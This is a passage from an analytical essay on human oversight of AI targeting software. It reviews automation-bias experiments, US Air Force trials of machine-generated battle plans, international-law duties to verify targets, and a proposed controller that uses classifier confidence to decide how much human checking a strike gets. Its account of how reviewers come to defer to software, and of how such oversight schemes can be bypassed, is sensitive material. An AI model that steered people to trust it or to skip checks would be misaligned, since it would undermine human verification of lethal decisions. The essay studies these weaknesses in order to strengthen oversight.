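| Vasconcelos and colleagues | The maze | Inferred from how often people accepted wrong answers | Varied, through harder and easier explanations | Yes |

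Yeh and colleagues measured only roughly where people looked. They recorded how long a target stayed within certain angles of the centre of the glasses, but note that a target could pass through the middle of the view unnoticed if the person's eyes were turned elsewhere. Similarly, software that logs when a reviewer opens an image does not record what the reviewer looks at.

The experiments differ most from real targeting in the last column. In all four, the evidence was separate from the machine, so a person who looked carefully could in principle discover the truth. Wrong advice about a maze, for example, doesn't change the maze. At Minab, by contrast, documents based on the outdated target entry would have matched it. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a careful look would help in a headquarters whose sources all depend on one record.

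In a hypothetical case, software proposes 100 wrong candidates, and relevant evidence is available for 90 of them. Reviewers open the evidence for 45 and understand it for 36. For about 25 of those, the evidence is independent enough to reveal the mistake. Reviewers therefore catch about a quarter of the errors, although the supplier could truthfully say that evidence was available for 90% of the candidates.

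Making evidence available for all 100 would raise the number caught only to 28. If reviewers instead opened the evidence whenever it was available, and understood it as often as before, they would catch about 50. A headquarters would therefore have to measure where most of the errors get through to know where best to spend money.

The organisers of an exercise could test how reviewers check evidence by adding candidate targets that they know to be wrong. The screen would link some of these to a recent image that reveals the mistake, and others only to documents that repeat it. The organisers could log what each reviewer opened, then ask her to describe what she saw before she learned the score. If reviewers rejected the wrong candidates only when the image was one click away, the problem would be the effort of finding it. If they opened the image and still approved the target, a faster link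 would not help, and they might need better training or help from somebody who knows the area.

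## Experiments on accepting machine advice under time pressure

A reviewer who has looked at the evidence can still abandon a correct judgement when the software disagrees with her. To measure how often this happens, researchers have people answer a question, show them the machine's advice and let them change their answer. Published rates range from about 4% to 67%, but much of that variation arises because researchers counted different sets of trials.

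### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing the wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In the five easier rounds the features were partly obscured, and in the harder ones a feature could be hidden completely.

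After answering, most participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was correct. Participants could then keep or change their answers.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that wears off with experience. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so people in the middle of the scale did not necessarily use the advice worse than those at the top. There were also few people at the top, since only 25 participants fully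 answered both quiz questions about AI.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. This is sensible, since someone who can't do the task has more to gain from advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, whether it was an AI or a human. The description made almost no difference to the public.

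The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so paying attention to testing could not help in the experiment, though it is a good habit outside the laboratory.

### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with an AI adviser for their main comparison. In the harder rounds, a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check. The table gives their results and two rough estimates that separate cases their figures combine.

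| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI wrongly disagreed (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
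| Kept a wrong answer when the AI correctly disagreed (rough estimate) | 51% | 80% |

The 3.9% figure understates the chance that a cadet accepts wrong advice, because it covers all 516 rounds and the AI was right in about half of them. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. This produced the estimates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%).

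The figures are higher almost entirely because they leave out the rounds with correct advice; the statistical adjustments changed little. If the AI was wrong in exactly half of the rounds, the rates are 20 out of 258 (7.8%) for cadets and 143 out of 796 (18.0%) for the public.

Even these figures include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so had no right answer to abandon. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and they switched to the AI's answer 20 times, or 10%. The same calculation for the public, who got 52% of the practice rounds right, gives about 35%. These estimates depend on the assumption about accuracy, but they are closer to what a commander would want to know.

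The figures of about 45% for rejecting correct advice are more misleading. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and then received the same answer from the AI therefore appears to count as having rejected the advice. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that they rejected 89% of it. In most of those 229 rounds, the cadet had probably already given the correct answer.

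With the same practice scores, about 199 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" would be agreements. The cadets would then have refused 30 of 59 chances to correct a mistake, or 51%, compared with 80% for the public. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, but the similar totals may hide an advantage for the cadets. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

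### How far the West Point result goes

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is probably a real difference, and skill is one of several possible reasons for it. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

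Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The academy teaches all cadets about AI, and these cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people. But West Point also selects its students, and the participants were volunteers (45% of those invited) who received a small amount of course credit. All attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

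The samples were also three years apart. Researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and experience with chatbots could easily affect whether someone changes their first answer on an AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much because recognising an aircraft's tail requires no knowledge of technology, but that applies only to the first answer.

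The cadets were future officers, not serving operators. None of them had a queue of several hundred candidate targets or a commander asking for more, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. An experienced targeting analyst might do better than the cadets because she knows the equipment, or worse because she is used to the software being right.

The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias. Every participant saw every aircraft and answered before receiving advice, so the experiment could not test whether people overlook things that software fails to flag, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike.

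The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible.

### Random advice about whether to kill

People gave in to machine advice far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 135 students, who worked with a robot in the room or projected on a wall, and 423 people online. They saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each photograph marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

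The robot then agreed with the answer half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The participants didn't know this. They answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the devastation from a drone strike.

When the robot disagreed, students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and online participants in 67.3%. When it agreed, almost everybody kept their answer. The robot disagreed at random, and participants' first answers were usually right, so its disagreements were usually wrong. Students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, and online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

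Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Its physical presence made no detectable difference to the students' decisions. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. This suggests that a targeting program doesn't need a face or voice to be persuasive.

### Why the two results differ

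Part of the gap between 3.9% and 67.3% comes from how the studies calculated their rates. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed, and included every change of answer, right or wrong. Applying the same method to Kahn and colleagues' counts shows that cadets changed their answers in about 19% of disagreements and the public in about 28%.

Those estimates may be too low. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public 23% across all the rounds with advice, including the harder ones and those with a human adviser. If the adviser disagreed with them half the time and every change was towards the advice, cadets would have switched in 28% of disagreements and the public in 46%. Both rates are still well below those Holbrook and colleagues found.

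The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could work out the right answer from the visible features and the guide. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, so a participant who doubted the robot had only her memory of an image she had seen for less than a second. She could take as long as she liked to decide, but she had nothing new to examine.

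Participants in the aircraft task also learned from the practice rounds how accurate they were, while those in the drone task never found out whether they or the robot had been right. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. If two independent advisers disagree and both options are equally likely, it makes sense to follow the more accurate adviser. A student who was right 72% of the time would therefore have good reason to defer to a robot that was right 85% of the time.

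The participants' reasoning may have been sound, but they had no good reason to think the robot was that accurate. It had told them it could make mistakes, and they had no record of its results. Israeli analysts were in a similar position once they stopped checking whom their strikes had killed.

Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, so their percentages shouldn't be used to predict how often a targeting officer would defer to a machine. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that people who are unsure and can't check will often defer to a machine whose accuracy nobody has shown them. A reviewer who has a score but no underlying data is in much the same situation.

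Participants were less willing to abandon a judgement that people were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies, which is mildly reassuring. Holbrook and colleagues think people might also resist wrong advice to harm more than wrong advice to hold back. But in a real headquarters, the reviewer often sees a candidate only after the software has labelled it a possible target, so she may never have formed her own judgement that the people there are civilians.

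To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. But their participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot gave its advice, and most still changed their minds when it disagreed. Answering first seems to offer limited protection against overtrust if people can't go back to the evidence behind their answer.

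### How often advice misleads and how far it moves people

Unlike these two experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared the same task with and without a time limit. Its evidence is medical and comes from 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI program, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In both sessions, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

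The software reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted how often the software misled experts about whether a sample had at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain genetic test. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert first placed the sample on the correct side of this threshold, then switched to the wrong side in line with the AI's advice. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 each. In another 29 cases, an expert corrected a mistake after receiving correct advice.

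The experts made the same number of these errors with and without a countdown, but the errors were larger with one. Their final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with one.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the experts gave the AI's figure across all the images. The weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 60%. Ignoring the statistical model's constant term, the expert's final answer would be about 36% without a countdown (0.57 × 20 + 0.41 × 60) and about 39% with one. If the truth is 20%, both answers are on the wrong side of the threshold, so a count of wrong decisions would not show the three-point difference.

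This example also suggests that the greater weight on advice can't explain most of the increase in error from 19.4 to 27.8. Even with the AI 40 points away from the expert, the extra weight adds only about three of the eight points. Time pressure may have affected the worst cases more than average ones, or the 19 cases with a countdown may have included harder images. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this comparison for significance because there were so few cases. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger, because a separate test found that increase statistically significant.

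The 7% may slightly overstate the AI's influence. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice. A control group that did the task twice unaided would have shown how many.

In targeting, the size of the shift matters most when a reviewer estimates a quantity, such as how many civilians are in a building. Software might lower her estimate from 12 to 8 without changing her decision, because both numbers are below the limit her commander set. A log of approvals and rejections would show no effect, but the commander would be weighing the strike against a figure that was too low. A countdown also only roughly imitates a busy day. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases waiting, as it does for target reviewers.

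### The US Air Force's tests of machine-generated options

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), of software that proposes military actions. Companies and an Air Force team built the tools within a week or two, and military staff from the United States and its allies worked on simulated problems with and without the tools. The table gives the published results.

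| Trial | Task | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against an object | Decisions seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| Second, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Accuracy similar to people's; not all options workable |
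| Third, September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the first trial's results. The staff worked unaided first and then used the software on similar problems, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Having half of them use the software first would have shown how much.

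In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need five hours to check a single problem, so in practice another filter would have to choose which solutions anyone saw.

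Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme and said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. An experienced officer might catch that, but probably not with only a few seconds per option. Claude blamed the mistakes on the short development time and expected later versions to account for such factors.

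The third trial produced the most impressive comparison. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports 97% for the best tool against 48% for humans in general. A fairer comparison would use either the average tool or the best human team.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and set them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the computers retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could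 use. An army would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. In its accounts, it mentions an assessment team in the first trial and researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing who collected data on the operators in the second. It does not name who judged whether the plans in the third trial would work, or say whether those judges knew which plans came from a machine. If they knew, it could have affected how they judged borderline plans, since the Air Force was also promoting the programme.

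None of these accounts describes a test with wrong intelligence inputs. The second trial began with an already identified target, and in the third the people and the software worked from the same briefing documents. The organisers watched for AI hallucinations, or made-up outputs, and Ohlund said they found none. But software can follow a false target record without making anything up. A plan to hit the building in Minab could have counted as workable because it had the right missile, route and timing, even though the building was a school.

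The trials therefore support the claim that software can speed up planning once the target is known, but they do not measure whether it helps staff notice a wrong target. It might help indirectly, because a team that saves 18 minutes on a plan could use ten of them to look at recent images. The organisers could find out by recording what staff did with the time they saved.

The Air Force continued the series with a trial in Las Vegas in May 2026 that combined several tools. DefenseScoop covered the trial, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that decisions were again faster. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another round in September.

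## Proposals for when a human must check the evidence

The Air Force's trials gave staff an already identified target, so nobody had to check whether it was the right one. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military.

Two other articles deal with doubt. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether a house, school or other normally civilian building is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't.

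The protocol does not define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The presumption also has no effect unless someone has a doubt. At Minab, the record described a military building, so an officer who read only that entry had no reason for doubt. The databases reportedly contained warnings that the intelligence was years old, which should have given the officer a reason to question it.

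The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but customary law still binds them. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers the duty to verify likely to be customary law, both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, an analysis of AI and artillery, explains that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions.

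The presumption of civilian status is less settled as customary law. Until July 2023 the Pentagon's manual said that customary law contained no such presumption. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that an army in doubt about a person's status must verify it carefully before attacking.

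### What is feasible when the attacker sets the pace

Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. For the captain of the Vincennes, that meant whatever his crew could check in a few minutes. A commander who schedules 1,000 strikes for the first day of a war also has no time to spend an hour checking each, but his own schedule created that shortage.

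Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that speed and scale can lead to violations of the duty to take precautions, especially when combined with software errors and reviewers' biases. They think that seeing decision support as a mere aid to humans has led regulators to neglect this risk.

An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, sets out a similar criticism and the Israeli military's answer. Critics say that generating targets rapidly leaves no room for meaningful judgement and so falls short of what is feasible. The military replies that it uses the software only to gather intelligence early in the targeting process, and that staff corroborate the target later. That is a good answer if the later steps use different evidence and staff have time for them. Officers' accounts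 of the early weeks of the war in Gaza suggest that neither condition was met for many junior suspects.

The wording of Article 57 partly supports the critics. It binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so it covers the officer who sets the number of targets as well as the reviewer who has a minute to check each one. It does not require an attacker to wait whenever he can, because surprise has military value and an enemy may use the time to disperse. A pace imposed by the enemy should therefore better justify a brief review than one the attacker chose, and an attacker who relies on his own schedule should have to explain what he gained from it.

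Blaming an individual's mistake can hide such choices. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether "human error" can be separated from the targeting software, since the software shapes how staff process intelligence and make decisions.

Some checks hardly slow a strike. Wolf notes that discussion of verification has focused on the person at the screen, and he identifies earlier opportunities to check. Lawyers can examine which groups of people the military treats as lawful targets. Staff can then question the method for classifying individuals and the features it uses, before anyone checks a particular person's classification or location.

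In the reported Lavender case, a careful reviewer could confirm that a man matched the definition of a "Hamas operative" without noticing that the definition wrongly included civil defence workers. Spending two eight-hour days correcting the definition would average less than two seconds for each of the 37,000 names.

### Letting the model's confidence decide

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff at the US Army War College, explains in detail how software could select which stages a person has to check. They expect a war between major armies to produce thousands of targets a day. If an analyst had to reinspect every detection, some targets would move or open fire while waiting in the queue.

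Their controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100. One is the classifier's confidence in a detection. The other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which he sets with a dial. Nine rules turn the two numbers into one of three levels of human involvement:

- **Minimum:** software finds the target, chooses a weapon and checks the risk to civilians and friendly forces. An officer then approves or rejects the strike.
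- **Moderate:** the process is the same, but a person must inspect the output if the classifier's confidence or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold.
- **Maximum:** a person verifies the output of every stage.

An officer makes the final decision at all three levels.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. In Lowrance and colleagues' example, a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high", while a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate". Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The output of every rule is minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) human involvement.

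| Confidence | Risk tolerance | Plausible recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.5 |

With these recommendations, the average is 0.5. The controller chooses minimum involvement below 0.25 and maximum above 0.75, so this target gets moderate involvement.

The design improves on a fixed cut-off by directing analysts to uncertain cases and making the commander state how much risk he is accepting. Lowrance and colleagues also recognise that no confidence score can reveal a target the software missed, so they want analysts to spot-check sensor data without cues.

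The main weakness appears when the reference data are outdated. Suppose the software is 95% confident that a building is a military compound because its data describe the site as it was ten years ago. If the commander's risk tolerance is high, only the final officer has to look. If the tolerance is at its most cautious setting, the last row of the table applies and the building gets moderate involvement. But a score of 95 probably passes the threshold, and the risk assessment probably passes too if it uses the same old description. The building again reaches the final officer without an earlier check, and his file contains the same mistake.

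The designers could change that row to require maximum involvement. People would then presumably check every candidate at the cautious setting, whatever its score, so the confidence figure would no longer save any time.

Lowrance and colleagues designed the controller mainly for newly detected military equipment, so it would be unfair to judge it only by a case like Minab. With such equipment, the greater danger is an image that differs from the classifier's training data. They warn that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer may fail on partly hidden ones in winter. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven's accuracy in identifying tanks fell to 30% in snow.

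The controller would help in snow only if the software's confidence fell along with its accuracy, which is far from certain. Unfamiliar vehicles usually scored above the cut-off in Thompson's radar software, so a controller that relied on those scores would have sent them on with little checking.

Lowrance and colleagues say that designers can add more inputs. The age of the newest independent evidence is an obvious candidate. It should probably work as a hard stop, because a simple average of two inputs pointing to minimum human involvement and one pointing to maximum would be 0.33, which is only moderate.

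Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a later version could learn from how often people correct the software. This could fail badly in a headquarters where reviewers accept almost everything, because the controller would treat the lack of corrections as evidence that checks were unnecessary. They left experiments to future work, so the paper does not show how often the controller would skip a check that mattered.

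### When a check is worth the delay

A simple model separates the software's confidence from the value of a check. Let *q* be the chance that a candidate is wrong, *d* the chance that the check reveals the error, *H* the harm of a wrong strike and *L* the loss from delay. The expected loss is *q* × *H* without the check and *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H* + *L* with it. The check is worth the delay when *q* × *d* × *H* is greater than *L*.

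The command vehicle had a match probability of 92.3% if the three reports were independent, and about 55% if the voice match overlapped with the others. The table shows how many times larger than *L* the harm *H* must be for a check to be worthwhile.

| Match probability | Check finds 10% of mistakes | Check finds 50% | Check finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 200 | 111 |
| 92.3% | 130 | 26 | 14 |
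| 55% | 22 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

Suppose the candidate may be a launcher about to fire at a town. A ten-minute check would lead to two deaths on average, and a mistaken strike would kill 20 civilians, so *H* is ten times *L*. If the check finds half of all mistakes, it is worth the delay when the chance that the candidate is a launcher is 55%, but not when it is 92.3%. A screen that displays 92% when the true figure is 55% would lead the commander to skip a check he should make.

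For a building that will still be there tomorrow, *L* may be little more than a few minutes of a reviewer's time and the delay to other candidates. Almost any useful check then passes the test, even at a match probability of 99%.

Rereading an outdated record might find hardly any mistakes, in which case, under the model, that check would not be worthwhile. It would then be sensible to replace it with a check that is more likely to find the mistake, such as examining a recent image.

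Checks can also reject real targets. If a check rejects 5% of them, and losing a real target is ten times as bad as the delay, the ratio required at 92.3% rises from 26 to about 38. This is a reason to train reviewers well, since overcautious reviewers make checking harder to justify.

### Why the law is not a formula

The commander chooses the value of *H*, and the formula allows him to set it low because the people at risk are foreigners, but the law protects them regardless of how much he values their lives.

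The model also assumes that the strike will go ahead unless the check prevents it, whereas the law may require the commander to hold fire. At a match probability of 55%, nearly half of such candidates are wrong. A commander with no time to check would struggle to defend most attacks at that probability, even if holding fire had serious consequences. A probability of 92% does not automatically settle the matter either, because the protocol contains no percentage at which doubt ends. The decision is judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information he had, and whether he could feasibly have got more.

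Even when the target is correctly identified, the attacker must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Some militaries use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths that helps determine who may approve a strike. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) warns that such numbers can push humanitarian concerns aside, and that the speed and scale of AI may make this worse. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2025), Dorsey argues that relying too much on computational models risks displacing the contextual judgement that proportionality requires.

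Wood and Rebera (2026) write in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a system could correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target yet miss a moral reason not to attack him. They believe experienced people can notice such reasons in ways that no set of rules could capture. Even if they are right, a reviewer still needs enough time and information to notice those reasons.

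The formula can still serve as evidence against an attacker. If a headquarters skipped a check that was clearly worthwhile by its own figures, it would have trouble arguing that the check was not feasible.

### Dates, links, reviewers and records

Lawmakers and researchers have suggested other safeguards, and the earlier cases point to several more. These safeguards address different mistakes, so the choice depends on where a headquarters fails to catch errors.

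| Safeguard | What it could catch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible record dates | An old entry that looks current | Thousands of targets carry the same warning |
| Links to sources | A mistranslation, or one intercept counted twice | The link opens a document that repeats the mistake |
| Independent second review | A reviewer's slip or an outdated description | Both reviewers read the same file |
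| Limit on candidates per reviewer | Mistakes that nobody had time to notice | Reviewers spend the extra time on poor evidence |
| Operator certification | Misread scores and misplaced trust | The test contains no wrong inputs |
| Assessment after strikes | Bad calibration and recurring errors | Nobody finds out who was in the building |

Showing a record's date takes almost no effort, but after Minab it seems clear that systems must also hold back a target with an old record until somebody checks it. Links need similar care. Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require systems to give operators enough information about their status and "decision logic". Faultless logic can still produce a wrong result from a false record, so the bill would be stronger if it also required the screen to show the source and age of each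 important input.

**Independent review.** In July 2026 three members of the House introduced a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But people had written the Minab record, so it might have counted as a non-AI source, while a new satellite image might not have counted if software had analysed it. A better rule would require a second source that could be right when the first is wrong.

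Two reviewers who each catch half of all mistakes will together catch 75% if they err independently, but only half if they miss the same ones. In the model, using an independent pair lowers the ratio required at 92.3% from 26 to about 17. The second reviewer should therefore look at different evidence and reach a conclusion before hearing the first reviewer's.

Another Senate bill, by Kirsten Gillibrand, would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. It has much the same weakness as the War College's controller, because a target based on an old record may not look uncertain or anomalous.

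**Limits on workload.** Just Security notes that none of the proposals it compared addresses the pace of AI-enabled operations, and asks whether people validating hundreds of recommendations can judge them independently. Wood and Rebera describe practical judgement as a finite resource, which suggests that a headquarters should limit how many decisions it demands of each person.

Human checks might need fewer staff than commanders fear. A Pentagon official stated in a sworn declaration that US forces had used Maven in deploying munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. If two reviewers had spent half an hour each on every target, the checks would have taken 2,000 working hours, or 63 people working eight hours a day for four days.

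An earlier Just Security article, citing research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that by the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people to work on reducing civilian harm. They worked across the department and had other duties, but the comparison suggests that having 63 reviewers is possible. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found the Pentagon had since started shutting down its civilian harm reduction programme despite a legal requirement to keep it.

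A cap on the number of candidates is probably better than a minimum review time for each, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Strikes in response to incoming fire would need an exemption, with records that let investigators check whether it was abused.

Kelly's bill would require operators to be certified in working with software as well as operating it, to take regular tests of manual target identification, and to retrain after software updates. It would also let them report concerns without fear of reprisal. These measures address weaknesses like those in the training of Patriot crews. A useful test would also include some incorrect target candidates with convincing scores.

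The bill's certification of the systems themselves is narrower, covering weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision, so it would not apply to Maven in its current role. A House proposal would extend Pentagon policy to software that supports or recommends the use of force, including in target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security expected the House and Senate to vote on a compromise defence bill in December or January.

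**Assessment after strikes.** Assessing a strike afterward can't protect the people it killed, but it can show whether the match probabilities were right, especially if assessors also check a sample of the candidates that reviewers rejected. Kelly's bill would require systems to keep the records needed for a later review, but according to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires reviews of civilian harm to which AI contributed.

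Without such records, investigators may not know which strikes to examine. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. It also calls for transparency about AI's role in the use of force.

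A moratorium would rule out strikes based on a system that scores people for membership of an armed group, but its effect on other software is harder to predict. A military could say that it based a strike on the target record, even if software had put that record at the top of the list. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that regulators should specify the type of system and its use, because criticisms of one type often don't apply to another. A ban on scoring civilians by their contacts would be easier to enforce than a ban on AI in general, and would still let an analyst use software to find a school in a satellite image.

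### The military case for speed

Officers have good reasons to resist delay. Lowrance and colleagues note that staff usually plan deliberate strikes 24 to 96 hours ahead, so a mobile launcher may have moved before the strike. Meanwhile, an enemy with similar technology will be looking for the officers' own troops. Lowrance and colleagues accept that reviewers could become a bottleneck even at the final stage, and suggest letting more officers authorise strikes and allowing busy headquarters to pass targets to other headquarters. These changes would preserve a human decision without making every target wait for the same person.

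Counterfire, in which an army shoots back at the artillery attacking it, is one of the best cases for acting quickly. A radar that tracks incoming shells provides recent evidence that something is firing from their point of origin, and every minute of delay may bring more shells. But the radar doesn't show whether there are families in the houses beside the gun. The rules on precautions and excessive civilian harm apply here too, as the Lieber Institute explains in its analysis.

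The argument from speed becomes weaker when officials extend it to targeting in general. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", and named targeting cycles among the activities that benefit from AI. Those cycles include strikes on buildings, where speed usually matters much less.

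*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page for what appears to be the same hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did little to test the military's argument.

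The critics' concern is consistent with the experiments, in which people often followed wrong advice when they had little evidence to check it against. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also warns that speeding up parts of the targeting process can encourage reliance on unverified outputs. But it doesn't follow that every strike should be slower, since a delay can lead to deaths and may not prevent a mistake.

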